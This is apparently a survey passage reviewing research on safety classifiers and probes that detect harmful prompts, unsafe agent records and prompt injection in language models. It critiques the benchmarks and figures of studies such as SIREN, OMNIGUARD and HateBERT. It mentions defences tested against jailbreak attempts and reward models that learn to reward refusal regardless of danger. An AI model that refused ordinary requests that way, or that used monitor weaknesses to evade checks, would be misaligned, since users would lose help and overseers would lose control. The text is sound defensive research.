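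Tanwar and Atanasova argue that the two objectives interfere, because models trained on both often do worse than the better of the two specialists, which are trained on only one. But each specialist does well on one of the two XSTest scores by making nearly the same choice every time. The average of the two scores is 52.2% for the harmlessness-only models, 51.4% for the helpfulness-only models and 75.0% for those trained on both. Only the last group distinguishes much between requests that deserve an answer and those that don't. This fits the toy example in which good behaviour depends on the product of danger and compliance. If every training prompt is dangerous, a model can learn to penalise compliance and ignore the danger.

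A larger backbone doesn't seem to fix this. With harmlessness data alone, the average of the two XSTest scores is 52.8%, 52.0% and 52.1% for the three sizes of SmolLM2, from smallest to largest. With both kinds of data, it is 67.9%, 78.5% and 83.1%, so a larger backbone helped only when the preference data trained the model to tell the requests apart.

The findings above concern only the reward score. The hidden states of a harmlessness-only model may still separate harmful from harmless responses well, since studies of chat models have found distinct internal directions for harm and refusal. Tanwar and Atanasova trained no probes, so they did not test this.

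### Removing neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the neurons behind these preferences. A neuron here is one entry of the wide layer inside each of a network's feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. They scored each neuron by its average activation,

s = average of a(x) over the texts x

where a(x) is the neuron's activation and the texts come from the type of data that the model learned from. The top 10% in a harmlessness-only model are its "harmlessness neurons". The name promises too much, because a neuron that was highly active on every kind of text would also qualify.

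Ablation means disabling part of a network to see what changes. Setting the harmlessness neurons to zero lowered the harmlessness-only models' average accuracy over the eight safety tests by about 12 points. Accuracy fell by 22 to 30 points on the six tests where refusing is right, but rose by 25 and 27 points on the two where answering is right. The effect also varied widely between backbones. SmolLM2 1.7B lost 24 points on average, while GPT-2 Large barely changed.

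Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that these neurons promote their own objective and inhibit the opposing one. However, general damage to the model would produce much the same results. If ablation makes scores noisier, accuracies above 50% will fall and those below 50% will rise. This happened in all 34 results for single-objective models on RewardBench's 17 subsets. The reward scores also moved closer to zero. Ablating random neurons did less harm, so the selected neurons affect the score, but this doesn't establish that they work against helpfulness.

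Tanwar and Atanasova found a smaller but more convincing effect in the models trained on both objectives, where they ablated only the neurons on the harmlessness list that were not also on the helpfulness list. Accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points on all six tests where refusing is right. It rose on the two where answering is right, from 62.3% to 68.5% on XSTest and from 55.3% to 65.0% on RM-Bench. Noise would have lowered those two figures towards 50%, so these neurons do seem to push the score towards refusal, although the experiment doesn't show whether they respond to danger.

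Of the neurons on at least one of the two lists, about 50% are on both, compared with 30% for random lists with the same number of neurons in each layer. Part of this overlap could come from neurons active on any text, which the random lists don't account for. Ablating the shared neurons in the models trained on both objectives lowered scores by 10.0 points on safety tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Ablating the neurons unique to either list lowered scores by at most 1.2 points.

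To find out what the shared neurons do, Tanwar and Atanasova copied the neurons' activations from each specialist into the model trained on both objectives, a method called patching. They scored a test +1 if the two specialists' activations moved the model's accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The average score on the safety tests was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons, so the specialists seem to use the same neurons in conflicting ways on safety prompts. The average on helpfulness tests was close to zero, which gives little support to the idea that the objectives conflict in general.

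These results come from small models and one preference dataset, HH-RLHF. Its harmlessness data may reward refusal more consistently than most preference data does. A study of larger models trained on more balanced data could find neurons that respond more specifically to harm.

### Reading a feature and changing it

Unlike probing, ablation and patching can show whether the reward score depends on information in the hidden state, because they change the network and measure the effect on the reward. This is useful for explaining why a reward model prefers refusals, but it matters less for building a harm detector from hidden states, since a probe can use information that the reward head ignores.

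Measuring how much each part of a reward model contributes directly to the reward is a poor substitute for intervening on that part. Nadaf (2026) tested this in *reward-lens* on two 8B reward models, one from Skywork and the other ArmoRM. The final hidden state is the sum of the outputs of 64 components, two in each of 32 layers, so multiplying each output by the reward head's weights gives that component's direct contribution to the score. Nadaf compared these contributions with the effect of patching in each component's activations from the rejected response. For safety, the rank correlation between the two was −0.07 on Skywork's model and +0.08 on ArmoRM, so the direct contributions barely predicted the effects of patching. Each figure comes from a single preference pair, because patching all the components takes about half an hour per pair.

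On a helpfulness pair, the components in Skywork's last three layers contributed most to the score, but patching them had almost no effect. Patching the first layers had the largest effect, probably because all later layers depend on them. Nadaf also applied the reward head's weights to the hidden states of earlier layers. On 200 safety pairs, the gap between the two responses' scores reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through Skywork's network, and 78% of the way through ArmoRM's. This measures where the hidden state becomes aligned with the reward head, so a probe with its own weights could still detect harm in much earlier layers.

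## Guard models compared with probes on general models

Several recent detectors freeze a general model and train a small classifier on its hidden states. They often beat released guard models, sometimes by more than 10 points of F1. This is weak evidence that training a guard adds little, because most of these comparisons train the classifier on the benchmarks' own data but use the guard's label without further training. When researchers trained the same classifier on the hidden states of a guard and of its backbone, the guard's hidden states gave higher scores each time, by 0.3 to 3.8 points.

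### How SIREN works

Jiao and colleagues built SIREN, a detector that combines information from every layer of a general model. At each layer, they take the hidden state and the activations inside the feed-forward block, average each over all tokens, and train a sparse linear probe.

Jiao and colleagues rank each layer's entries by the absolute size of their weights and keep the shortest list that makes up at least a set share of the total, usually 60% to 90%. They call the kept entries that layer's "safety neurons". If five entries had 40%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 10% of the total weight, a 60% threshold would keep the first two. On Llama 3.2 1B, a 60% threshold keeps 571 of 32,706 entries, and the finished detector has an average F1 of 84.0. A 90% threshold keeps 4,214 entries and gives an average F1 of 85.8.

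Each layer then gets a weight

αₗ = (fₗ − f_min) / (f_max − f_min)

where fₗ is the F1 of layer l's probe on validation data, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest F1 of any layer. The best layer gets a weight of 1 and the worst gets 0. On the two smallest backbones, this adds 1.3 points compared with weighting all layers equally. Jiao and colleagues multiply the safety neurons by their layer's weight, join them into one long list, and train a small neural network with two or three hidden layers to classify it.

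SIREN leaves the backbone unchanged, and on Qwen3-4B the classifier it adds has only 14 million weights. But the final network can combine entries non-linearly, so SIREN is much more flexible than a linear probe.

### SIREN against guards with the same backbone

Jiao and colleagues compared SIREN on four general models with guards that other developers had fine-tuned from the same models. Judging by their names, the Llama models are only pretrained and the Qwen3 models are instruction-tuned. The table gives the average macro F1 over seven datasets.

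| Backbone | SIREN on the general model | Guard's own label | SIREN's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 (Qwen3Guard) | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.7 | 70.7 (Llama Guard 3) | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7 | 83.4 (Qwen3Guard) | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 77.0 (Llama Guard 3) | 9.3 |

SIREN scores higher on all four averages, but not on every dataset. Both Qwen3Guard models beat SIREN by more than 2 points on WildGuardMix and slightly on ToxicChat. SIREN's biggest leads over them, 15.4 and 12.9 points, are on the dataset OpenAI collected for its Moderation API. Without that dataset, SIREN's average lead over the Qwen guards drops to about 2 points.

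SIREN also had the advantage of training on 236,528 examples from the training splits of the same seven datasets, while the guard models ran as released. Its training data included 1,344 OpenAI moderation examples, exactly 80% of the number OpenAI published as a test set (1,680). SIREN therefore probably trained on examples that are used only to test other detectors, and this is the dataset where its lead is largest.

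Training on a dataset's labels also teaches a classifier that dataset's boundary between safe and unsafe. Moving this boundary can change scores a lot, as Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes show. In the tests by Jiao and colleagues, the smallest Qwen3Guard caught 95% of the harmful examples in PKU-SafeRLHF but only 63% in Aegis. SIREN's precision and recall were close on every dataset. Jiao and colleagues suggest that general models already have a consistent concept of harm, which safety fine-tuning can distort. A simpler explanation is that SIREN had seen labels from every dataset and the guards hadn't. Setting a separate threshold for each guard on each dataset would help to test this explanation, but Jiao and colleagues didn't do so.

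A linear probe on a single layer does worse than the guard. On Qwen3-4B, the best layer's probe has an average F1 of about 79, roughly 4 points below Qwen3Guard-4B, even though the probe also trained on the benchmarks' own data. Probes on the middle layers score highest, above the probe on the last layer. SIREN's 8-point gain over the best single-layer probe comes from combining layers and using a non-linear network. Jiao and colleagues didn't try a linear classifier on the combined entries, so we can't tell which matters more.

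### Reasoning traces that SIREN had not seen

Think, a benchmark from the Qwen Team, is a fairer test because SIREN wasn't trained on it. The Qwen Team gave harmful prompts to three reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and people then marked where the reasoning became unsafe. SIREN beat the guards on text from all three models, with an average lead of 11.2 F1 points at the 8B size. Llama Guard 3 1B's performance fell to chance level, while SIREN still did well on the same backbone.

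SIREN leads Llama Guard 3, the only 8B guard in the study, by 9.3 points on the seven familiar datasets. Its lead is no smaller on unfamiliar text, which is good evidence that SIREN didn't just memorise the quirks of its training data. But Llama Guard is the weaker of the two guard families, and the test still uses its label without adjusting the threshold.

Jiao and colleagues also ran SIREN on unfinished reasoning to see how early it would flag unsafe content. It caught more unsafe cases than Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard model trained specifically for this task, at every point from the end of the unsafe passage to 256 tokens later. However, this part of the test used only unsafe reasoning, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored perfectly.

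### Other probes against released guards

In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) tried a similar approach on harmful prompts in 73 languages, 20 of which are ciphers such as base64. To pick a layer, they measured how similar each layer's hidden states were for an English sentence and its translation, then subtracted the similarity for unrelated sentences. Layer 57 of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B had the highest average score across natural languages. They then translated 2,800 labelled prompts from Aegis and trained a network with two hidden layers on about half of the languages.

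OMNIGUARD's average accuracy on six multilingual benchmarks is 86.4%, compared with 83.2% for PolyGuard, a guard model trained on 1.91 million examples. Verma and colleagues also fine-tuned PolyGuard on OMNIGUARD's training languages, then tested both on seven English benchmarks translated into languages that neither was trained on. OMNIGUARD scored 81.9% and PolyGuard 75.1%. However, OMNIGUARD uses a 70-billion-parameter backbone, while PolyGuard's has 7 billion parameters and comes from another model family.

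The averages also favour detectors that flag a lot. One baseline is a HarmBench classifier that judges responses, so it flags almost no prompts. It scores below 0.3% on nine of the 13 benchmarks, which means those nine contain almost only harmful prompts. A detector that flagged everything would score nearly 100% on them. On the other four, which mix toxic and ordinary text, the released PolyGuard beats OMNIGUARD by 1.4 to 3 points. The fine-tuned PolyGuard also leads by about a point on the two mixed benchmarks in the test of new languages.

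The comparison between layers is more useful because it keeps the model and classifier the same. Average accuracy on the four mixed benchmarks is 73.4% with layer 57 and 59.1% with the last layer. MRMBench's last-layer probes could therefore badly understate what a general model represents.

OMNIGUARD also adapted quickly to a new format, harmful prompts disguised as Python programs. Its accuracy began near chance but reached almost 100% after fewer than five examples. Several guards improved more slowly, but they saw the examples only in their prompts, whereas OMNIGUARD updated its weights.

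In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a six-layer network on the final token's hidden state from the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. It got an F1 of 99.1 on WildJailbreak, 82.7 on BeaverTails and 83.5 on Aegis 2.0. The WildJailbreak result is less impressive than it looks, because they left out the disguised requests and drew the training and test examples from the same pool.

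The guards' scores come from other papers, so the test conditions may differ. On Aegis 2.0, the probe beats WildGuard (81.9) and Llama Guard 3 (77.3). On BeaverTails, it trails WildGuard (84.4) and is 7 points behind the best guard, BeaverDam (89.9), which the creators of BeaverTails trained on that dataset. The probe also learned from BeaverTails training data.

Khatri and colleagues conclude that safety information exists in hidden states "in linearly separable form", but their experiments can't show this because they trained only a six-layer network, not a linear probe.

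### Reading a guard's own hidden states

A guard model's labels and those of a new classifier trained on a general model's hidden states come from different hidden states and different classifiers. Training the new classifier on the guard's hidden states as well would isolate the effect of the guard's training.

Few researchers have compared guard models with probes on general models. In *ShieldHead*, Xuan, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on a language model's last-layer states, with labels for individual tokens as well as whole sentences. They report state-of-the-art results on XSTest and SafeRLHF. But their classifier monitors a chatbot's hidden states while the chatbot writes, so it is another probe on a general model.

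*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) comes closer, because it replaces the guard's written label with a linear classifier on its final hidden state. The final hidden states of its backbone, Qwen3.5-0.8B, have typical entries of about 4.2. With the usual random starting weights, the classifier's scores would have a standard deviation of about 2.7 before any training, so the developers start all the weights at zero. The scale of the hidden states can therefore affect how a linear classifier trains, which makes scale a more plausible cause of MRMBench's failed probes.

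In an appendix, Jiao and colleagues also trained SIREN on the hidden states of two guard models, so these results can be compared with those from the general models.

| Backbone | Guard's own label | SIREN on the general model | SIREN on the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 83.4 | 86.7 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.0 | 86.3 | 87.1 |

Classifiers on the guards' hidden states score 0.9 and 0.8 points higher than classifiers on the general models' hidden states. Replacing Llama Guard's own label with the output of a new classifier on its hidden states adds 10.1 points. Most of SIREN's original lead therefore comes from a new classifier that fits the benchmarks, and hardly any can come from general models having better hidden states.

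Even the small advantage for guards may not be real, since Jiao and colleagues used one random seed and give no margins of error. Combining SIREN detectors from three general models also reaches 87.7, so the guards don't seem to contain much that other general models lack. However, guard training should help most when labels are scarce, and SIREN had more than 200,000. All the test data came from familiar datasets. A test with 50 labels and an unfamiliar dataset could give quite a different result.

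### Fine-tuning and probing with the same data

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, ran a better-controlled version of this experiment on a different kind of text. They used records of agents, which are language models that use tools such as email or payment systems. The task is to decide from the full record of an agent's messages and actions whether it did anything unsafe. Their six benchmarks contain 9,487 records, including 1,900 for testing.

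They turned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B into guard models by fully fine-tuning them to output "safe" or "unsafe". They then trained classifiers on the hidden states of the original and the fine-tuned models. Each comparison used the same backbone, training records and test records. The linear probe could use any one layer, chosen on validation data, with the last token, the average over tokens or both. A more flexible multi-layer classifier worked much like SIREN. These are the average macro F1 scores.

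| Backbone | Classifier | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Linear probe | 80.7 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Multi-layer | 86.2 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Linear probe | 81.6 | 85.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Multi-layer | 85.4 | 87.0 |

Fine-tuning improves the linear probe by 3.6 and 3.8 points. Each average has a 95% margin of 1.5 to 1.9 points, so the margin for the difference between two averages is about 2.5 points, and both gains are probably real. The multi-layer classifier gains only 0.3 and 1.6 points, which could be due to chance. One would expect this pattern if fine-tuning mostly makes information already in the backbone easier for a linear probe to read.

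The fine-tuned models' own labels score 84.2 and 85.8, almost the same as linear probes on their hidden states, so a probe adds little when a guard has trained on the benchmark's data. The large gains from probing Llama Guard more likely come from a mismatch between its training and the benchmarks than from a weakness in how guards produce labels.

Fine-tuning also moved the best layer for the linear probe from layer 22 to layer 33 of 36 in Qwen, and from layer 16 to layer 32 of 32 in Llama. This fits the theory, since the loss acts directly on the last hidden state. Comparing only the last layers would have exaggerated the benefit of fine-tuning.

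More than half of the linear probe's gain comes from one benchmark, TraceSafe, where its F1 rises by 12 points on Qwen and 15 on Llama. TraceSafe's unsafe records are safe ones altered in twelve set ways. The fine-tuned models may therefore have learned to recognise those alterations, which would be of little use elsewhere. On OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of agents working with real tools, fine-tuning left the probe's score unchanged on Qwen and lowered it by 3 points on Llama, which is within the margin of error.

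### Benchmarks left out of training

Jiao and Anderson tested transfer for the frozen general models but not for the fine-tuned models. They trained the classifiers on five benchmarks and tested them on the sixth, leaving out each benchmark in turn. For comparison, the table includes AgentDoG-4B, the strongest released guard in their study, which its developers built for agents.

| Detector | All six benchmarks in training | Test benchmark left out |
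|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-4B, as released | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| Linear probe on Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| Multi-layer on Qwen3-4B | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| Multi-layer on Llama-3.1-8B | 85.4 | 63.5 |

AgentDoG's training is the same in both columns and its score hardly changes, so the two sets of test records are about equally hard. The classifiers on general models lose roughly 20 points. The Qwen probe's lead over AgentDoG shrinks from 18.4 points to 1.5, and the Llama probe falls behind. The multi-layer classifiers keep leads of 4.6 and 2.4 points. They were also trained on only about 7,900 records, compared with the roughly 50,000 that AgentDoG's developers kept from an initial 100,000.

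Jiao and Anderson also checked how much of the difference comes from thresholds. They picked a new threshold for each guard on each benchmark, using the same labelled records the probes were trained on. This raised Qwen3Guard's average from 38.4 to 54.4, Llama Guard's from 52.2 to 60.9 and AgentDoG's from 62.3 to 65.5. At its usual threshold, Qwen3Guard had flagged fewer than 1% of TraceSafe's unsafe records. The linear probe on Qwen still led the best guard by 15 points, but it had been trained on these benchmarks' training data.

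### What a guard's label leaves out

A model's hidden states can contain a distinction that its output label doesn't reflect. Jiao and Anderson tested this with 180 pairs of TraceSafe records. In each pair, the messages and actions are identical, and only the description of the agent's tool differs. In one pair, the tool logs in to Twitter. The safe version describes its two inputs as a username and a password, while the unsafe version calls them "u" and "p" and doesn't explain them.

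The labels of all three guards gave the unsafe record in a pair the higher score at or below the chance rate of 50%. A probe instead scored each record by how far its hidden state lay along the average difference between unsafe and safe records. On new pairs, it ranked up to 94% correctly inside the guards and up to 98% inside the general models. Making the same edit to a tool that the agent never used lowered the probe's accuracy on Qwen3-4B to 54%, so the hidden states reflect which tool matters.

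The guards' training neither removed this information nor made it easier to detect. It is unclear whether the distinction counts as harm. The direction comes from pairs with exactly this fault, and there is little reason to expect a guard trained to detect dangerous content to flag a badly documented tool.

For openly harmful content, hidden states have a much smaller advantage. Jiao and Anderson used 258 pairs from HAICOSYSTEM, a collection of simulated conversations with agents. In each pair, only one agent produced harmful content. The guards' own scores ranked more than 70% of these pairs correctly, compared with 73% for the best layer of the general model Qwen3-4B. In the general models, the directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use were almost at right angles, so a probe trained on one kind of harm can't be relied on to detect the other.

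### Accuracy and cost in practice

Linear probes can be useful even if they don't outperform guard models, because they can take far less compute. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared the two as defences against attempts to get Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their linear probe used all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. The fine-tuned classifiers were separate models, one built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from an internal model about a third of its size. The team set every detector to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a dataset of ordinary chatbot use.

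On about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break the safeguards, the probe did better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the Haiku classifier. The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, but it flagged more harmless science questions than the fine-tuned classifiers did. It also had the advantage of a larger backbone, and it was trained on scores from a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, though Cunningham and colleagues found that ordinary labels worked about equally well. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes.

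To illustrate the cost, Cunningham and colleagues use Google's Gemma models. A linear probe on all layers needs one multiplication and one addition for each entry of each hidden state. For a model with L layers and D entries per state, that is

2 × L × D = 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

with the values they give for Gemma 3 27B. Running a separate guard takes about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token for Gemma 3 4B, which is about 21,000 times as many.

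This saving depends on already having the hidden states. A company that runs its own chatbot has them, because the model computes them to write its answer. Someone who wants to check text from another source must first run it through a model, which removes most of the saving. Jiao and colleagues estimate that guards need about four times as much computation as SIREN, because a guard writes a label of about four tokens. But their formula for guards leaves out the computation needed to read the 128 input tokens. If SIREN also has to read the text from scratch, the guard processes 131 tokens and SIREN 128, a difference of about 2%.

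Probes can be faster than guard models, because a guard writes its label one token at a time. Jiao and Anderson timed their probe on Qwen3-4B at 40 milliseconds per record, including the pass through the model. AgentDoG took 53 milliseconds to write a two-token label, and Qwen3Guard took 215 to write about 13 tokens. Much larger speed-ups, such as the 300-fold one that *ShieldHead* reports, apply only when the chatbot has already done the main computation.

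Probes also take less time to train. Jiao and Anderson needed 0.36 hours for a linear probe on Qwen3-4B and 2.11 hours for full fine-tuning. Most of the probe's time is spent computing hidden states, which a developer can save and reuse for other probes. However, guards can gain some of the same speed. With its linear classifier, *HaloGuard 2.0* gives a verdict at every token of a response in one pass, without generating a label.

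## Small encoders trained on abusive or unsafe text

Researchers were training small networks to recognise abuse before guard models existed. A later study put the same classifiers on one of these networks, HateBERT, and on its unmodified backbone, keeping both frozen. This kind of comparison is rare for larger models. HateBERT scored about 2 points higher on average. In a second study, two guard models and a small encoder trained on attack labels barely outperformed a general model, but the backbones differed and the test was easy.

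### Two ways to specialise an encoder

Unlike a chatbot model, an encoder such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, computes each token's hidden state from the whole text, including the tokens after it. BERT is poorly suited to generating text but convenient for analyzing it, because it outputs hidden states that another program can use. *Detecting Harmful Online Conversational Content towards LGBTQIA+ Individuals* (2022) applies BERT to abusive conversations and lists its two pretraining tasks, which are filling in words hidden from a text and judging whether one sentence follows another. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers and 110 million parameters.

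The usual way to turn BERT into a harm detector is to add a classification layer and fine-tune on labelled texts, which produces a safety-trained encoder. The other way is to continue the fill-in-the-blank training on abusive text, which needs no labels. This exposes the network to a lot of abuse, but without labels the loss does not train it to separate harmful texts from harmless ones.

### HateBERT

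*HateBERT* (Caselli, Basile and colleagues, 2021) took the second route, retraining BERT on about 1.5 million comments from communities that Reddit had banned for hosting or promoting offensive, abusive or hateful content. The retraining made 100 passes over the comments and took 18 days on one graphics processor. As a check, Caselli and colleagues had both models complete the sentence "Women are ___". BERT's top three completions were "excluded", "encouraged" and "included", while HateBERT's were all insults.

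Only about 17% of the Reddit comments used to train HateBERT contained a word from a list of strongly offensive terms. Much of what HateBERT learned may therefore be how people write on Reddit, which is quite different from the books and Wikipedia articles BERT was trained on. A copy of BERT retrained on the same number of ordinary Reddit comments would help test this, but the published comparison includes only HateBERT and the original BERT.

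Caselli and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on three sets of labelled tweets. OffensEval counts any profanity or insult as offensive. AbusEval relabels the same tweets using a stricter definition that excludes isolated swearing and messages without a target. HatEval counts only hate speech against women and migrants. The table gives macro F1. The first three rows are averages of five runs, and the others come from the best run of each model.

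| Training data | Test data | BERT | HateBERT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | OffensEval | 80.3 | 80.9 | +0.6 |
| AbusEval | AbusEval | 72.7 | 76.5 | +3.8 |
| HatEval | HatEval | 48.0 | 51.6 | +3.6 |
| OffensEval | AbusEval | 72.6 | 75.0 | +2.4 |
| AbusEval | OffensEval | 71.0 | 71.3 | +0.3 |
| OffensEval | HatEval | 54.5 | 54.7 | +0.2 |
| AbusEval | HatEval | 61.1 | 62.4 | +1.3 |
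| HatEval | OffensEval | 57.2 | 54.3 | −2.9 |
| HatEval | AbusEval | 59.0 | 55.5 | −3.5 |

HateBERT leads whenever the training and test data come from the same dataset, although its 0.6-point lead on OffensEval is no larger than the variation between runs. Its lead is six times as large on AbusEval, which has the same tweets as OffensEval but different labels, so the benefit depends a lot on how the annotators define harm.

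Caselli and colleagues conclude that HateBERT also transfers better than BERT, but the table gives that claim little support. Transfer between OffensEval and AbusEval changes only the labelling rule, since the tweets come from the same collection. In the last four rows the tweets change as well, and HateBERT has two small gains and two larger losses. After training on HatEval, it caught 18% of the offensive tweets in OffensEval, against 22% for BERT. Its precision was also lower, at 47% against BERT's 54%. If HateBERT had caught fewer tweets because it had learned HatEval's narrow definition more faithfully, its precision should have been at least as high as BERT's.

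HatEval is also an unusual training set, because both models scored about 11 to 13 points higher on its test set after training on AbusEval than after training on HatEval itself.

### HateBERT and BERT with their weights frozen

Fine-tuning changes the whole network, so these results don't measure how well HateBERT's original hidden states separate abusive from non-abusive text. Masud, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection*, froze both models and trained only a classifier on top. They used seven datasets, three random seeds, and several classifiers, ranging from a linear one to a small neural network with a 512-unit middle layer. The figures below are macro F1, averaged over seeds and rounded to whole points.

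| Dataset | BERT, linear | HateBERT, linear | BERT, complex | HateBERT, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | 69 | 75 | 77 | 78 |
| Davidson | 77 | 82 | 79 | 84 |
| HateXplain | 67 | 69 | 68 | 72 |
| Dynabench | 66 | 68 | 67 | 70 |
| ToxiGen | 78 | 78 | 80 | 81 |
| OLID (the OffensEval tweets) | 66 | 65 | 69 | 73 |
| Founta | 89 | 88 | 89 | 89 |

This is close to the comparison needed, because HateBERT started from BERT and both use the same classifier and labels. With the linear classifier, HateBERT scores higher than BERT on four datasets, the same on one and slightly lower on two. Its average lead is about 2 points with either classifier.

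Masud and colleagues draw a more sceptical conclusion, that BERT with a complex classifier can match a specialised model. This holds when the specialised model, HateBERT, has only a linear classifier. When both models use the complex classifier, HateBERT leads again on most datasets, so the complex classifier doesn't replace specialised training.

Training one layer along with the classifier shrinks the gap between HateBERT and BERT much more. With the best layer and seed chosen for each model, HateBERT leads by at most 1.4 points on any dataset. HateBERT's retraining seems to make abuse easier for a new classifier to detect, and a little fine-tuning on labels gives BERT most of the same benefit. Jiao and Anderson saw something similar in guards for agents, where fine-tuning helped a linear probe more than a flexible one.

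The 2-point lead is also small compared with the variation from random seeds. In a separate test, Masud and colleagues froze five copies of BERT that differed only in their pretraining seed, and trained classifiers on them from three different starting points. Scores ranged from 64.7 to 73.1 on OLID and from 74.5 to 79.2 on Davidson. Some of this variation should cancel when HateBERT is compared with BERT, because HateBERT started from the weights of one BERT, but there is only one HateBERT to test.

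### BERTweet and the effect of writing style

Masud and colleagues also recommend testing BERTweet, an encoder pretrained on 850 million tweets with no special focus on abuse. They found that it outperformed HateBERT, and when one layer can train, it does score higher on six of the seven datasets, by 0.2 to 1.3 points. When the network stays frozen, however, it scores lower on all seven. Their results therefore only partly support the idea that pretraining on general online writing helps more than pretraining on a lot of hateful text.

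The frozen result may come from badly trained classifiers. BERTweet's linear classifier gets a macro F1 of 41.9 on OLID with one seed. The OLID test set has 240 offensive tweets out of 860, so a classifier that labels every tweet inoffensive also gets 41.9. The same kind of failure seems to explain the three identical scores on MRMBench.

The learning rate also matters. Masud and colleagues froze 84 successive copies of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, saved during its pretraining, and trained a linear classifier on each. Hate detection peaked at around the second copy and then fell quickly. They suggest that a model that hasn't yet mastered standard English is better suited to the messy language of hate speech. But on Davidson, most of the drop occurred because the classifier was undertrained. Its score fell from 75.0 on the second copy to 54.7 on the third. With a learning rate ten times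 higher, the scores were 81.3 and 76.0.

These differences between encoders look small compared with the drop in score when an encoder is tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. BERTweet scored 81.7 on OLID after training on OLID, but 52.0 after training on Dynabench. Its score on Dynabench fell from 78.3 to 49.1 when it was trained on OLID instead.

### General sentence encoders

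A sentence encoder turns a sentence into one vector and is trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. Some moderation systems store the vectors of known unsafe prompts and block any new prompt whose vector is close to one of them. This works only if prompts with nearby vectors are also alike in safety. *Safe-Embed* (Kim, Jung et al., 2024) tested whether this holds for 11 general-purpose encoders.

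They first took pairs of similar prompts from XSTest, one safe and one unsafe, and measured how close the two vectors were. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Encoders differ greatly in how similar they make any two sentences. For random prompts, the average was 0.09 in one encoder and 0.72 in another. The researchers therefore rescaled each value:

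(cosine − average for random pairs) / (1 − average for random pairs)

A score of 0 means the safe and unsafe prompts are no closer than random ones, and 1 means their vectors point in the same direction. Questions about history were the hardest, averaging 0.64. Most encoders barely distinguished asking why Hitler attacked Poland from asking why he was right to do so. Context was the next hardest, at 0.59, because the encoders gave similar vectors to questions about stealing a car and questions about stealing one in the video game *Grand Theft Auto*. They did better with figures of speech (0.36) and words with two meanings (0.42).

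The second test asked whether unsafe prompts of the same kind end up near each other. Kim and colleagues used 939 prompts in 12 categories of harm. For each prompt, they found the ten closest others and counted how many were in its own category. The average of this share over a category is its "categorical purity":

purity = average of (neighbours in the same category / 10)

Purity was highest for requests for personal information, stereotypes and unethical actions, and lowest for disinformation, hate speech and false information. Kim and colleagues attribute the low purity to the breadth of the last three categories. A request to spread a rumour about 5G networks has little in common with one to post the same comment on thousands of websites, though both count as disinformation.

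The successes may simply reflect similar topics and wording. Two requests for a colleague's contact details would be close even in an encoder that represented nothing about harm. Every prompt in this test is unsafe, so high purity can't show that the encoder would separate harmless requests for contact details from harmful ones. Larger categories also get higher purity by chance, because more of the possible neighbours belong to them.

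Larger Sentence-T5 models did better on both tests. From the smallest (110 million parameters) to the largest (4.86 billion), similarity between safe and unsafe prompts fell from 0.68 to 0.60, and categorical purity rose. This pattern did not hold across model families. LLM2vec-Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, had the lowest similarity of all 11 encoders, at 0.57, but its purity was about the same as that of a Sentence-T5 model with 335 million. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large had lower purity than the smallest Sentence-T5. The encoders also differ in architecture and training data, and the two tests measure different things, so neither gives a general ranking.

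Cosine similarity also understates what a probe could find, because it gives every entry in the vector the same weight. Suppose the vectors for a safe and an unsafe prompt are (10, −1) and (10, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, but the second entry alone separates them. *Safe-Embed* shows that harm is seldom a large part of a general sentence vector. This is a problem for systems that search by similarity, but not necessarily for one that trains a classifier.

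### The same classifier on special-purpose models

Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024), in *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, did train classifiers, and they trained them on every layer of both general and special-purpose models. They call their method penalized logistic regression, but the software they name fits the labels by least squares. With labels of +1 and −1, it minimises

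Σ (y − w·h − b)² + 10 · ‖w‖²

where the last term keeps the weights small. The result is still a linear probe.

They tested it on unsafe prompts and on prompt injection, meaning attempts to make a chatbot ignore its instructions. The general models were chat versions of Qwen 2.5. The special-purpose models were two sizes of Llama Guard 3 for unsafe prompts and, for prompt injection, a BERT-type encoder with 184 million parameters that ProtectAI had fine-tuned from DeBERTa v3. The table gives the best weighted F1 (an average over the classes, weighted by their size) and the number of training examples each probe needed to beat GPT-4o.

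| Task | Model whose hidden states the probe used | Best F1 | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | Qwen 2.5 0.5B Instruct | 95 | 15 |
| Unsafe prompts | Llama Guard 3 1B | 96 | 55 |
| Unsafe prompts | Llama Guard 3 8B | 96 | 55 |
| Prompt injection | Qwen 2.5 0.5B Instruct | 98 | 55 |
| Prompt injection | ProtectAI's DeBERTa v3 | 98 | 75 |

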